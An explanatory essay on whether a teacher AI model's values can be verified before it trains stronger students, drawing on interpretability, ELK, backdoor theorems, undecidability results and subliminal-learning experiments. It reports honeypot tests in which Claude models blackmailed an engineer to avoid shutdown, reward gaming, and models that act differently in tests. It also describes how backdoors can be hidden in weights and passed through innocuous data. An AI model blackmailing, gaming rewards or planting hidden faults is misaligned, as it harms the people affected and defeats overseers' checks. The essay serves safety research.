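# Whether a teacher model's values can be verified before it trains stronger models

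## The proposal to verify one teacher and train later models from it

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to act as people would want them to, including in situations that nobody planned for. Developers design a training process that produces a modern system's behaviour, rather than writing that behaviour line by line, and the results are sometimes unexpected. The behaviour therefore depends heavily on the examples the system learns to copy and the scores it learns to raise.

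People can supply those examples and scores, but so can another AI model. The model that supplies them is the teacher, the model being trained is the student, and whatever the student learns to match or maximise is the training signal. Developers have long used large teachers to train small, cheap students. The harder case is a student that is, or will become, more capable than its teacher. Here developers want the teacher to pass on its values, meaning the stable tendencies that determine what a model does across situations, including untested ones.

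The gap in that plan is that somebody would have to know the teacher's values were good. To close it, Joshua Clancy, who has a master's in data science from Tsinghua University in Beijing and works on AI by himself, suggested picking one teacher, studying it until people fully understand it, and letting it train all later models. He made the suggestion in a comment on the forum LessWrong, where ryan_greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues (2023) had been debating, in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, what studying a network's insides could do for safety.

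### What there is to study inside a network

A neural network is a long calculation made of many small, similar steps. Each unit, or neuron, multiplies each of its inputs by a stored weight, adds up the results and passes on the total, usually after a simple adjustment such as turning negative totals into zero. For inputs x₁, x₂, …, a unit computes a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b), where f is the adjustment and b is one more stored number. If the weights are 2 and −1, the inputs are 3 and 4, and b is zero, the unit passes on 2.

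Training changes the network's weights. Once training stops, the weights stay fixed, and the network uses the same ones for every input. The activations are the numbers that the units compute from an input, so they differ from one input to the next. A language model's calculation ends with a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again.

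Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* points out that the network is only a simulation, and anyone running it can look up every neuron, trace what it connects to and watch it respond to a question. They still lack an explanation of what the numbers mean. Mechanistic interpretability tries to provide one by working out what a network's internal components compute. In the LessWrong dialogue, Greenblatt defined it as matching low-level components to parts of algorithms that a person can follow, then building up to an understanding of the whole network.

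*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides the work of interpreting a network into three steps. Researchers take the network apart into simpler pieces, form hypotheses about what each piece does and how the pieces interact, and then test the hypotheses. Even the first step is difficult, because a single neuron, the natural choice of piece, tends to respond to several unrelated things. The algorithms a network learns can also be strange. A person might do modular addition (the arithmetic of a clock face, where 9 plus 5 makes 2) by simple carrying, but researchers found that a small network that had learned the task used a Fourier transform, a technique that represents numbers as combinations of waves.

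Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network's decision-making as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour successfully, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to reach some other practical goal. A plausible explanation of a few neurons falls well short of that. Researchers would have to understand Clancy's teacher well enough to predict its behaviour on arbitrary inputs, because it would later judge things that no one had seen when they studied it.

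### Clancy's proposal and habryka's questions

The proposal is appealing partly because interpretability is slow and developers keep releasing new models. If one network does all the teaching, Clancy argued, the whole field could put its effort into that one. The idea fits fairly well with how researchers in the field see their task. Neel Nanda, a prominent interpretability researcher and one of the dialogue's participants, had told the podcast AXRP (2023) that he saw the core of the field as taking a single model checkpoint (a saved copy of a network's weights) and understanding it, even if that took a long time.

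The proposal also appeals because the teacher could provide a better training signal. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trying things and collecting rewards, often for results that a simple program can check. Clancy's example was a reward for having eggs at coordinates x, y when the goal is an omelette. A robot could earn full marks by rolling the eggs into place without cracking any, and it might find a worse way to earn them. A teacher that understood what an omelette is and why people want one could judge the attempt as a person would. Clancy thought such a signal would be harder to cheat. He also gave the example of an AI that kills everyone in order to cure cancer, a plan that a teacher with a decent grasp of morality would never reward.

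He wanted people to design the teacher as well as read it, so that its feedback would reflect much of our worldview and morality. He admitted that somebody would then have to decide what that morality was. He said the proposal covers aligning AI with humans, but not aligning humans with one another.

The dialogue's moderator, who posts as habryka, replied by asking why a teacher network would be better than humans at training a student, and how our understanding of the teacher's internals would help the training.

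Clancy's answer to the question about humans was practical. A network can produce far more feedback than people can and react at the speed of the student, and people are inconsistent. Those points seem right, but his account of the mechanism, which went back to the eggs and the omelette, only partly answers the question. A capable teacher would give rich, discriminating feedback whether or not anybody understood how it worked. Understanding how it works gives people a reason to trust the feedback where they cannot check it. Clancy acknowledged this with the words "If we know it is aligned", but he did not say how anyone would know this, and the exchange stopped there.

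He had made a large concession in his opening comment. The method needs a teacher with a good general model of the world, and by the time such a network exists, he wrote, "perhaps we are already in the danger zone". A network that can foresee what would follow from a proposed cancer cure knows a lot about people and institutions, and that knowledge would help it mislead its examiners if it had a reason to. A weaker teacher would be safer to keep and probably easier to study, but its feedback would drift back towards the coordinates of the eggs. Developers could confine a strong teacher to scoring text, with no tools or internet connection, while they studied it. This would limit what the teacher could do directly but wouldn't affect what its students learned from it.

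### Four channels from teacher to student

Clancy spoke of "feedback" in general, but a teacher can train a student in several ways, which differ in how much they transfer to the student and how much of that a person can inspect. Suppose a buyer asks a car dealer's chatbot whether a used car has been in a crash, and the car has. A teacher in the chatbot's place might give a 90 per cent probability to starting its answer with "Yes", 7 per cent to "Unfortunately" and 3 per cent to "No".

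The simplest way for the teacher to train the student is to write text for it to imitate. The developer collects the teacher's answers, and the student learns to predict them token by token. Most of the answers will begin honestly. Before training, people or another model can read the collection and remove the lies.

The developer can instead train the student on the teacher's full token probabilities. The student learns to reproduce all three numbers at this position, and the teacher's probabilities at every other position in the text. The usual measure of the mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum over all tokens of p log(p/q), where p is the teacher's probability for a token and q is the student's. It is zero only when the two models assign the same probability to every token. The full probabilities give the student much more information per word than the text alone. They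 also pass on the teacher's 3 per cent leaning towards a lie, which someone reading only the teacher's answer would probably never notice.

In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher only scores its tokens. A common score is log(p/q), where p is the teacher's probability for the token and q is the student's. Suppose the teacher puts 90 per cent on "Yes" and 3 per cent on "No", while the student puts 50 per cent on "Yes" and 40 per cent on "No". Writing "Yes" then scores log(0.9/0.5), or about +0.6, and writing "No" scores log(0.03/0.4), or about −2.6. The student is corrected on the text it actually produces, including mistakes the teacher would never make. The teacher must therefore reliably score text quite unlike its own, and a student stronger than its teacher will produce a lot of it.

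With preference labels and rewards, the teacher judges whole answers, either by picking the better of two replies or by scoring a single one. Developers often train a separate network, called a preference model, on thousands of these choices and use its output as the reward. Training then changes the student in whatever way raises the reward. The student does not have to write like the teacher, and it may find answers that the teacher could recognise as good but could not have written. This makes the method the natural choice for training a student that is meant to surpass its teacher, but the same freedom lets the student find answers that the teacher wrongly marks as good. Clancy's omelette is an example of this kind of training, since his teacher judges the results and does not demonstrate the cooking.

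### Models already do this for their successors

Much of what Clancy imagined has since become ordinary practice, except for the full understanding of the teacher. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has said that it trained earlier models with Constitutional AI, in which an AI supervised training using a written list of principles and the model received no human data on harmlessness. By January 2026, when Anthropic announced a new and longer constitution, Claude was using the document to construct several kinds of training data, including responses in line with its values and rankings of possible responses, all of which can be used to train future versions. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists "several Claude models" among its authors. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) says more generally that frontier models now contribute to the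 development of their successors.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest description of a teacher model at work. The researchers wanted to stop Claude models from misbehaving in honeypots, which are staged scenarios that tempt a model to do wrong. In one, the model learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and finds evidence in the company's emails that he is having an affair. Some models blackmailed him.

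Their best remedy was a set of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives careful advice. Claude drafted and revised the users' questions, answered them under instructions to follow the constitution, and then rewrote each answer after being given the relevant part of the constitution. Models trained on these conversations misbehaved in roughly 1 per cent of honeypots, compared with 19 per cent when the researchers left out the final rewrite.

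The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4 as the teacher rather than the larger Claude Opus 4, because Opus 4 was more prone to this kind of misbehaviour. So they did select a teacher for its values, but they judged it by its behaviour in tests and did not try to understand its mechanisms. Before the extra training, Sonnet 4 still misbehaved in about 22 per cent of the honeypots. Its students could do much better because they learned from what Sonnet 4 wrote under instructions, with the constitution at hand and a chance to revise. This is encouraging, since it suggests that a student need not inherit all its teacher's faults. It also complicates Clancy's plan, because the training signal depends on the prompts, filters and revisions as well as on the teacher, so verifying the teacher alone would not verify the signal.

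In the same project, models did less well at judging than at writing. The researchers used a language model to select about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant had resisted the temptation to misbehave, and trained on those, but misbehaviour fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. Filtering by the scores of the preference model used in training gave an even worse result. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that the preference model, much like Claude at the time, was poor at recognising good behaviour in such scenarios. This is a small, real example of a teacher model judging badly in unfamiliar situations.

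### The three claims behind the proposal

Clancy's plan works only if the teacher's values are good, people can know that they are, and the signal carries those values into a student more capable than the teacher.

Any of these can hold while another fails. A developer might have a good teacher but no way to tell it from a bad one, in which case a good result from building on it would be luck. A developer might know a great deal about the teacher, and the student could still learn the wrong lesson from its scores. Or the transfer might work well and spread a fault that everyone had missed.

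Verifying that a teacher's values are good requires evidence strong enough to rely on. A search that finds no fault is weaker than that, because its value as evidence depends on how likely it was to find a fault if one existed. In Claude's constitution, Anthropic asks the model not to undermine human controls, partly on the grounds that humans cannot yet verify whether an AI's values and capabilities are good enough for people to trust its judgement.

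The claim about transfer also forces a choice that Clancy did not discuss, between using one teacher for every generation and letting each student teach the next. He wanted a single teacher for "any future students". That avoids a second verification, but the gap between teacher and student grows with each generation, until the teacher can barely follow the work it marks. If each student teaches the next, the gap stays small at each step, but errors accumulate. If each handover had a 95 per cent chance of preserving the values, independently of the others, ten handovers in a row would succeed about 60 per cent of the time. Developers could stop the decline by verifying every new teacher, but they would lose the advantage of verifying only one. How far a weak teacher can improve a stronger student, which researchers study as weak-to-strong generalisation, therefore matters to both versions.

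### What "aligned" would have to mean

Clancy's condition was that we know the teacher is aligned, but people use "aligned" in at least three ways. They may mean that a model behaves well in the tests its developers have run, that it would also behave well in situations nobody has tested, or that it has goals we would endorse if we could see them clearly.

Good behaviour in tests is by far the easiest of these to establish, but it is not enough. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5's developers trained it on artificial honeypots like the ones in the test, and its rate of blackmail in the test fell to nearly zero. Yet Kutasov and colleagues found that in situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model whose training put more weight on the reasons for good conduct. Anyone choosing a teacher by its blackmail score could have confidently picked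 Sonnet 4.5. The researchers call this sort of training risky because it can make misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it.

Something similar happens in networks that have nothing to do with ethics. Sharkey and colleagues mention image classifiers that identified a fish by the fingers of the fisherman holding it. Such a classifier does well on any test made up of anglers' photographs, but for the wrong reason, so it fails on a fish in a river. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of the problem, hope for a tool that could detect whether a model's outputs look good "for the right reasons".

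This weakness matters more for a teacher than for most models. Many of the requests an ordinary chatbot gets are similar to the ones in its tests. But a teacher of stronger students has to mark kinds of answers that did not exist when its developers tested it, and because the students are trained to get higher marks, they will tend to find the errors in its marking. So the proposal needs at least a teacher that would behave well in untested situations.

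It is less clear whether the proposal also needs a teacher with goals we would endorse. Good goals do not guarantee good marking, because a model may also do harm through mistaken beliefs or a limited understanding of its context, as Anthropic notes in its announcement of the constitution. A teacher with bad goals might mark fairly for as long as it had nothing to gain by doing otherwise. Knowing the teacher's goals would be useful mostly for predicting how it would mark when it could gain by marking unfairly, since those situations are among the hardest for testers to stage convincingly. The goals would arguably make no difference if the marks were good in every situation, because the students receive only the marks, but testers can only sample the situations a teacher might face. The teacher's weights, together with the rule for picking tokens, already determine how it would respond to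 all of them, which is the reason to look for an answer inside the network.

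## What theory says about verifying a network's values

The obvious way to check a teacher is to test it. Suppose its developers draw n answers at random, have the teacher mark them, and find no bad marks. If the teacher's true failure rate is p, the chance of finding none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The developers can rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, any failure rate that would make this result less than 5 per cent likely. The highest rate they cannot rule out satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. Because ln(1 − p) ≈ −p when p is small, this rate is about 3/n.

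After 10,000 clean tests, the failure rate is probably below 0.03 per cent. But a teacher may write 10 million training labels, and at a rate of 0.03 per cent, 3,000 of them would be bad. To lower the bound to one bad label in 10 million, the developers would need 30 million clean tests, three times the number of labels.

Even that bound holds only if the training inputs resemble the tests, and a stronger student's answers may not. A teacher that can tell a test from real work might mark the two differently. The developers must also be able to recognise a wrong mark, which gets harder as the students improve.

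*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that safety claims are hard to verify because they need evidence that a system won't do certain things even under pressure, whereas most AI research demonstrates what a system can do. It recommends treating a safety claim as a conjecture and subjecting it to severe tests. This is good advice, since developers who search for failures will find more of them than developers who sample at random. However, they can no longer use the 3/n bound, because their tests aren't a random sample.

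### From behaviour to values

Even if the developers knew exactly what the teacher would do in every situation, they couldn't deduce what it valued. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, while studying software that learns what people want by watching them. They split an agent into a reward function R, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns R into behaviour and includes all the agent's biases and mistakes. The behaviour, or policy, is π = p(R). An observer sees π and has to infer R from it.

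Any reward function fits the observed behaviour, because some planner (a procedure for turning rewards into actions) would turn it into that behaviour. The planner could even ignore the reward. For example, a teacher that always gives honest answers high marks may value honesty and act on its values competently. It may also value nothing and mark by fixed habit, or value dishonesty and be perfectly incompetent, always choosing the mark that its values rank lowest. All three accounts predict the same marks, so no further test could tell them apart.

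Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that preferring simpler explanations doesn't rule out silly ones like the perfectly incompetent liar. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that generates the explanation. Let −p be the planner that does with R whatever p does with −R. Then (−p)(−R) = p(R), since the two minus signs cancel. Adding two minus signs barely lengthens a program, so the exact opposite of an agent's values explains its behaviour about as simply as the values themselves. An explanation in which the agent has no values is even simpler, because a program that already contains the behaviour needs almost no extra length to add that the agent has none. A sensible explanation needs a longer program because it has to specify which actions were mistakes and how bad they were, though Armstrong and Mindermann support this last claim with a qualitative argument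 and not a proof.

People judge what others want all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which aims are likely and which mistakes are normal, and that they can't have learned these from observation alone. Nobody knows whether the same assumptions suit a neural network.

This ambiguity would be acceptable if the developers knew every mark in advance, but in practice they see only a sample. It also matters if a student picks up the teacher's reward function and pursues it more competently. A competent student pursuing R would do the opposite of one pursuing −R, even though both explanations fit the teacher's behavior equally well.

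The developers might ask the teacher what it knows, but Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explain in *Eliciting latent knowledge* why its answers could be misleading. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. The AI predicts what the camera would show after each of many sequences of actions, then carries out the one whose predicted footage looks best to people. Some of the best-looking footage would come from plans in which somebody has swapped the diamond for a fake or tampered with the camera. The AI has to take the swap or tampering into account to predict the footage correctly, so information about it is somewhere inside the AI.

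The developers add a "reporter", a network component that reads the AI's internal calculations and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They train it on scenes simple enough for people to know the right answers. Two kinds of reporter would do perfectly on those scenes: a "direct translator", which converts the AI's own picture of the situation into human terms, and a "human simulator", which reports what a person watching the video would believe. They disagree only where the video would fool a person, and those scenes are missing from the training data because nobody could label them. If the people labelling the easy scenes make a few mistakes, the human simulator scores higher than the direct translator because it copies the mistakes.

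A teacher trained on human ratings is in much the same position. It may have learned to recognise good answers, or answers that people would rate as good. The two differ on work that people can't check, which is the work its stronger students will produce.

ARC describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. Adding an incentive doesn't obviously solve it. ARC's *ELK prize results* discusses a suggestion to favour reporters whose answers vary more with the AI's internal state, on the theory that a human simulator would mostly ignore that state. But a reporter could use the state as a source of random numbers to choose among stories that a person would find plausible. Its answers would then vary with the state without being true. *Two challenges for ELK* raises the separate problem of how to tell a network's beliefs from the other things it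 represents.

This argument comes from a deliberately pessimistic method. One researcher proposes a training strategy, and another describes a network on which it would fail. The strategy is rejected even if that network is only possible, so the argument doesn't show that ordinary training produces human simulators. Christiano and colleagues found it plausible that a reporter would learn to translate honestly, because the AI already understands the scene, but they had no way to guarantee it.

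### What the weights can hide

So far, the examiner could only observe the teacher's behaviour and ask it questions. The teacher's developers can also inspect its weights, which should help, but in the worst case a fault can be hidden in the weights so that no one who inspects them can find it.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, consider a bank that pays an outside company to train a network that approves or refuses loans. A dishonest company could build in a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with the right key reverse a decision by changing an application very slightly, such as in the last digits of the amount requested. Testing the network on ordinary applications would not reveal the backdoor, because the applications that trigger it almost never occur by chance.

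The researchers proved two main results, both resting on standard cryptographic assumptions about which mathematical problems are too hard to solve in a reasonable time. The first is that any model can be given a backdoor such that an examiner who can only run the network has no efficient way to find even one input on which it differs from a clean version. The second is that, for certain simple kinds of network, even an examiner with the complete weights and all the training data has no efficient way to tell the backdoored network from a clean one.

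In the stronger result, the company uses the agreed data and follows the agreed training procedure, but tampers only with the random numbers that go into it. A bank that watched the whole run would see nothing wrong unless it had supplied the random numbers itself or had proof that they were random. Retraining the finished network for a while may not remove the backdoor, as Goldwasser and colleagues showed that some of their backdoors survive it.

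These theorems rule out an inspection method that can find every fault in every network. But they concern a dishonest trainer, and are not evidence that honest training produces such faults by accident. The stronger theorem also covers only networks far simpler than a language model.

Ordinary faults may be easier to find, because nobody deliberately hid them. With these, the worry is about the explanation an examiner reaches. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual standards of mechanistic interpretability single out one explanation of a network's behaviour. They trained a network to compute "exclusive or", which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three units each, small enough for them to check every possibility.

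Méloux and colleagues tried the two strategies that researchers use on larger models. The first is to find a circuit, a part of the network that reproduces the behaviour when the rest is removed, and then work out what each of its units computes. They found 85 circuits that reproduced the behaviour perfectly. Each had, on average, about 536 consistent readings of its units as logic gates, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations. The second strategy is to start with a candidate algorithm and look for its intermediate steps inside the network. To test a match, researchers change a step in the algorithm, make the matching change in the network, and check whether the outputs still agree. Méloux and colleagues tried two different algorithms. Both passed perfectly, and together they fitted the network in 159 ways.

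The problem worsened as the network grew. When the hidden layers went from two units to five, the median number of explanations under the circuit strategy rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on more logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates. That is mildly encouraging for language models, which must fit many tasks into their weights, but these toy networks are far simpler than language models, as Méloux and colleagues acknowledge.

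They also give the pragmatic reply that an explanation may not need to be unique if it predicts the network's behaviour and lets people control it. That reply works well for "exclusive or", because an examiner can check all four basic inputs and the rival explanations make the same prediction for each. A teacher has far more possible inputs than anyone can check, so two explanations could fit everything its examiners had seen and still predict different marks for a new kind of answer. Non-uniqueness is a problem in that case, so the explanations should be held to Sharkey and colleagues' standard of prediction "on arbitrary inputs".

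### No general certificate

A more ambitious plan is to find a procedure that certifies whether any given AI system is aligned, but long-established theory is discouraging. Suppose a checker could always determine correctly whether a program would ever mark a lie as good. Take any program M, and write a second program that runs M to the end and then marks a lie as good. The second program misbehaves exactly when M finishes, so the checker could determine whether any program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that in every case. Rice's theorem extends this result to every property of what programs do, except those that all programs have or all lack.

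Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, applies this family of results to alignment. In a 2026 paper he reviews, Ayushi Agarwal extends the undecidability to alignment properties of systems that can run arbitrary programs. Agarwal adds that finitely many observations cannot generally certify such a property over an unlimited range of inputs. Großmann concludes that nobody can certify alignment in general across the open-ended conditions in which people use AI.

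A single pass through a network is simpler than an arbitrary program because it always finishes and, if the input has a maximum length, there are only finitely many inputs. Examiners could in principle try them all, but with 100,000 possible tokens there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ inputs of 1,000 tokens, far too many to try in practice. Shortcuts may exist, but none is known to work quickly for every network. Großmann notes that checking even simple properties of ReLU networks, whose units turn negative totals into zero, is NP-complete, which means that every known method takes an impractically long time on the worst cases.

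These results concern worst cases. A proof that no fast method works on every network doesn't show that any particular network is hard to verify, just as 1,000,000 is easy to factor even though factoring large numbers is hard in general. Großmann acknowledges that the results don't make every restricted system hard to verify and that narrow alignment problems may be solvable, although his title is more sweeping.

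Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that no algorithm can certify general AI systems infallibly, completely and quickly. He allows that a computer could settle the question for one fixed, finite system, though perhaps not in any reasonable time. But he says there can be no general method for determining whether a certified system will still be safe after it changes itself. In his view, having a second AI check the first doesn't solve this, because an AI good enough to do the checking would itself need checking. The more hopeful result for fixed systems applies to Clancy's teacher, whose weights are frozen, but not to its students, because training changes them.

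Proving that a teacher has good values also requires a definition of good values that is precise enough for a proof. ARC lists a mathematical function that scores how good a model's outputs are as one of the things its own programme needs. The ARC researcher who wrote the list thinks this is the most neglected part of the work. A narrower property, such as never approving code that deletes its own logs, would be much easier to define but would cover much less.

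### Estimating behaviour from the mechanism

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), by Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues, used explanations of how networks work to prove guarantees about their accuracy. The networks were small transformers (the type of network behind today's language models) trained to pick the largest of several numbers. You can prove how accurate such a network is by running it on every possible input, but the proof is then as long as the list of inputs. If you understand how the weights produce the answer, you can cover many inputs with one step of reasoning. Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies and tried them on 151 trained networks. Shorter proofs seemed to need more understanding, and more faithful explanations gave tighter guarantees.

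A proof avoids the problem of rival explanations, because its validity doesn't depend on which explanation suggested it. But real weights contain small irregularities that no explanation accounts for. The proof has to allow for the worst case of each one, and these allowances add up until the guarantee is nearly worthless. Another limitation is that the task, picking the largest number, has a right answer that everybody agrees on.

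ARC aims for good estimates instead of strict proof. It wants to calculate from a model's weights how often the model would do something catastrophic, without first seeing an example in tests. The developers could then train the model until the estimate was low enough. The current version of the idea starts from a conjecture ARC calls the matching sampling principle, which is easiest to understand through a very small example.

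The unit from earlier has weights 2 and −1 and turns negative totals into zero. Suppose its two inputs are independent random numbers from a standard bell curve, with mean 0 and variance 1. We can estimate its average output by running it on a thousand random pairs and averaging the results. We can also calculate the average from the weights and the description of the inputs, without running the unit. The total 2x₁ − x₂ follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 2² + 1² = 5, and turning the negative half into zero leaves an average of √5/√(2π), or about 0.89.

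In a larger network, the estimator works layer by layer. It uses the distribution of the inputs to compute summary statistics for the first layer, uses those to compute statistics for the second, and so on to the output. After the first layer, the numbers no longer follow neat bell curves and they depend on one another, so the estimator must track more statistics to stay accurate. The matching sampling principle is the claim that, for any network design and desired precision, some estimator of this sort does at least as well as sampling, on average over networks of that design with random weights.

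ARC calls such estimators "mechanistic", and admits that it has no clear definition of the word. The working rule is never to assume that behaviour you haven't seen resembles behaviour you have. In ARC's example, you want to know whether whole numbers up to 2³⁰, about a billion, more often have an even or an odd number of prime factors. You score each even case +1 and each odd case −1, and estimate the average score. If you check 1,000 numbers and find 520 even cases and 480 odd ones, the estimate from sampling is 40/1,000, or 0.04. A mechanistic estimator presumes that the two cases are equally common and that one number's score gives no information about another's. The 1,000 checked numbers then contribute 40 to the total and the rest are expected to contribute zero, so the estimate is 40 divided by 2³⁰, or about 0.00000004.

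Under this rule, we could not conclude from 10,000 clean tests that a teacher has a low failure rate. The tests would be evidence only about those 10,000 inputs, and any claim about other inputs would have to follow from how the teacher works. That seems right for a network that may have learned to look good in tests. But it also makes the method depend on its starting presumptions, and the ARC researcher says that an estimator like the one for prime factors could perform terribly if they were wrong.

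Training makes these simple estimates wrong. A network with random weights hasn't been trained to do anything, so its units rarely work together in ways that the simple calculation misses. A trained network has many such arrangements, which ARC calls structure. ARC's response relies on a belief, shared by many mathematicians, that a surprising regularity always has a reason. If a trained network's behaviour is far from the estimate, some structure should explain the gap, and the estimator could use it as "advice" to improve the estimate.

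To find that structure, ARC plans to watch training and record each piece as it enters the weights. It doesn't want to rely on studying the finished network because most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond its behavior. If weights could end up in that state, inspecting them wouldn't help. The training history still might, because it can be a much shorter description of the network than the weights are. For example, the rules of the games, the learning procedure and a random seed fully determine the weights of AlphaZero, a system that learned board games by playing against itself, though getting the weights from these takes a lot of computation.

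The programme has made the most progress on networks that have no structure to find. ARC has an algorithm that estimates the average output of simple layered networks with random weights and normally distributed inputs more efficiently than sampling does. The ARC researcher reports that they don't fully understand a single non-trivial example of finding structure and using it as advice. They have only recently turned the problem of real-world inputs into definite technical questions. Nobody has managed to specify precisely the tool that would detect when an output looks good for the wrong reasons.

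ARC accepts learning about a model's inputs by sampling, because nature, unlike the model, has not been trained to fool anyone. This raises a difficulty for teachers in particular, since their inputs come largely from students that are being trained to get high scores from them. The students' answers may need to be treated with as much suspicion as the teacher itself.

In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano, who has come back to lead the organisation, describes its programme as two bets. The first is that everything a computation does has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the behaviour was, so an automatic search could keep up with training. He thinks this is less likely than not. He gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work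 obsolete. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a good chance they will know within six to twelve months. The programme therefore offers almost nothing for verifying a teacher that exists now, but of the approaches covered here, it is the most direct attempt at the kind of evidence the proposal needs.

### What is left open for one teacher

The impossibility results mostly concern a checker who must be able to judge any network, including the worst case. A developer who only has to check a teacher it trained itself is in a much better position. It chose the data and the random numbers, it can save the weights at every stage of training, and it has no reason to plant a backdoor against itself. It can also freeze the teacher and limit the length and type of answers that the teacher marks. If the teacher proves too hard to understand, the developer can discard it and look for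 one that is unusually easy to check.

The advantage shrinks if the developer doesn't control everything that goes into training. Much of the data comes from the internet, where other people can plant things in it, and AI models increasingly write training examples and code for their successors. An earlier model with bad values would then be in roughly the position of the bank's dishonest contractor. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a contractor with enough control over the training could exploit it without leaving any trace that an efficient inspection would find, but they don't establish whether a model could do the same.

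The developer could also try to show something weaker than that the teacher has good values, such as that it gives fewer than some number of bad marks on a certain type of answer, with a stated level of confidence. The theory doesn't rule this out, and tests can already show it for answers like the ones tested. It is harder to show for answers from students that don't exist yet. An explanation of how the teacher marks might make that possible, but only if its predictions stayed correct on answers that weren't used to find it.

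## Experiments on what a flawed teacher passes to its student

A developer who can't rule out a hidden fault in a teacher may try to keep it from reaching the student by reading the training data and removing anything bad. Researchers can test how well this works by giving a teacher a known trait, having it produce data unrelated to the trait, and checking whether a student trained on those data acquires the trait anyway.

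A flawed teacher often passes its flaws to its student. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues use the term "subliminal learning" for cases where a student picks up a teacher's trait from data with no visible connection to it. They described the effect in *Subliminal learning* (2025), and *Nature* published their study in April 2026.

### Preferences hidden in lists of numbers

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard experiment. Researchers give the teacher an instruction such as "You love cats. You think about cats all the time." They then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers, such as 378, 232, 489, 550. A program discards any reply that contains anything except numbers and separators. The researchers train the student, a fresh copy of the same model without the instruction, to imitate 10,000 of the remaining replies. Finally,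 they ask the student about its favourite animal in 50 different ways and count how often it mentions cats.

Cloud and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as a teacher. The Spanish news agency EFE reported in *Los modelos de IA pasan «subliminalmente» rasgos no deseados* that a student of an owl-loving teacher named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent for a student whose teacher had no favourite. Teachers passed on preferences for other animals and for trees in the same way.

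The researchers also tried teachers that gave harmful answers. They removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, but the students still encouraged crime and violence. Hughes (2026) took the headline *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'* from one of these answers.

Cloud and colleagues acknowledge that a favourite animal is a very simple trait and say that more complex ones need further study. A later paper, *Beyond Owls* (2026), reports that abilities and backdoors can also pass through unrelated data. In one experiment, the researchers trained a teacher to count how often a letter occurs in a list of words, then had it answer ordinary requests that involved no counting. Training a student on those answers raised its letter-counting score from 27.3 to 59.8 per cent, compared with the teacher's 95.2 per cent.

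The student may also acquire a trait similar to the teacher's instead of the same one. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, gave teachers a favourite out of 30 colours, cities or animals and measured how much more likely the student became to name each of the 30. In 75 per cent of cases, some other answer gained more than the teacher's favourite. This is less surprising given that there were 29 other answers, but the ones that gained tended to be closely related to the favourite. For example, a teacher that favoured emerald pushed its student further towards green than towards emerald. A tester who knew the teacher's fault could therefore look for it in the student, find little, and miss a similar fault.

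### Why the starting weights matter

Cloud and colleagues found the effect mainly when teacher and student came from the same original model, and they proved a theorem that helps explain why. Under the theorem, one sufficiently small training step on any output of the teacher moves the student's weights towards the teacher's, whatever the training inputs are (as stated in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026).

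A short calculation shows why. Let θ₀ be the weights that both models start with, and θ₀ + δ the teacher's weights after it acquires its trait. If δ is small, the teacher's outputs on the training inputs differ from the student's by about Jδ, where J is a table of how much each output changes when each weight changes. Suppose the student takes one step of gradient descent, the usual training method, to shrink the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. With step size η, its weights change by ηJᵀJδ. The dot product of this change with δ measures how far it points in the teacher's direction, and equals η‖Jδ‖². A square can't be negative, so the change never points away from the teacher.

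For example, suppose a network has two inputs and two weights, and its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The trait is a high output for the inputs 0 and 1, which the teacher acquired through a 0.3 increase in w₂. The student trains only on the teacher's output for the inputs 1 and 1. That output is 0.3 higher than the student's, so with a step size of 0.1, both of the student's weights rise by 0.03. Its output for the inputs 0 and 1 then also rises by 0.03, even though it has never trained on them.

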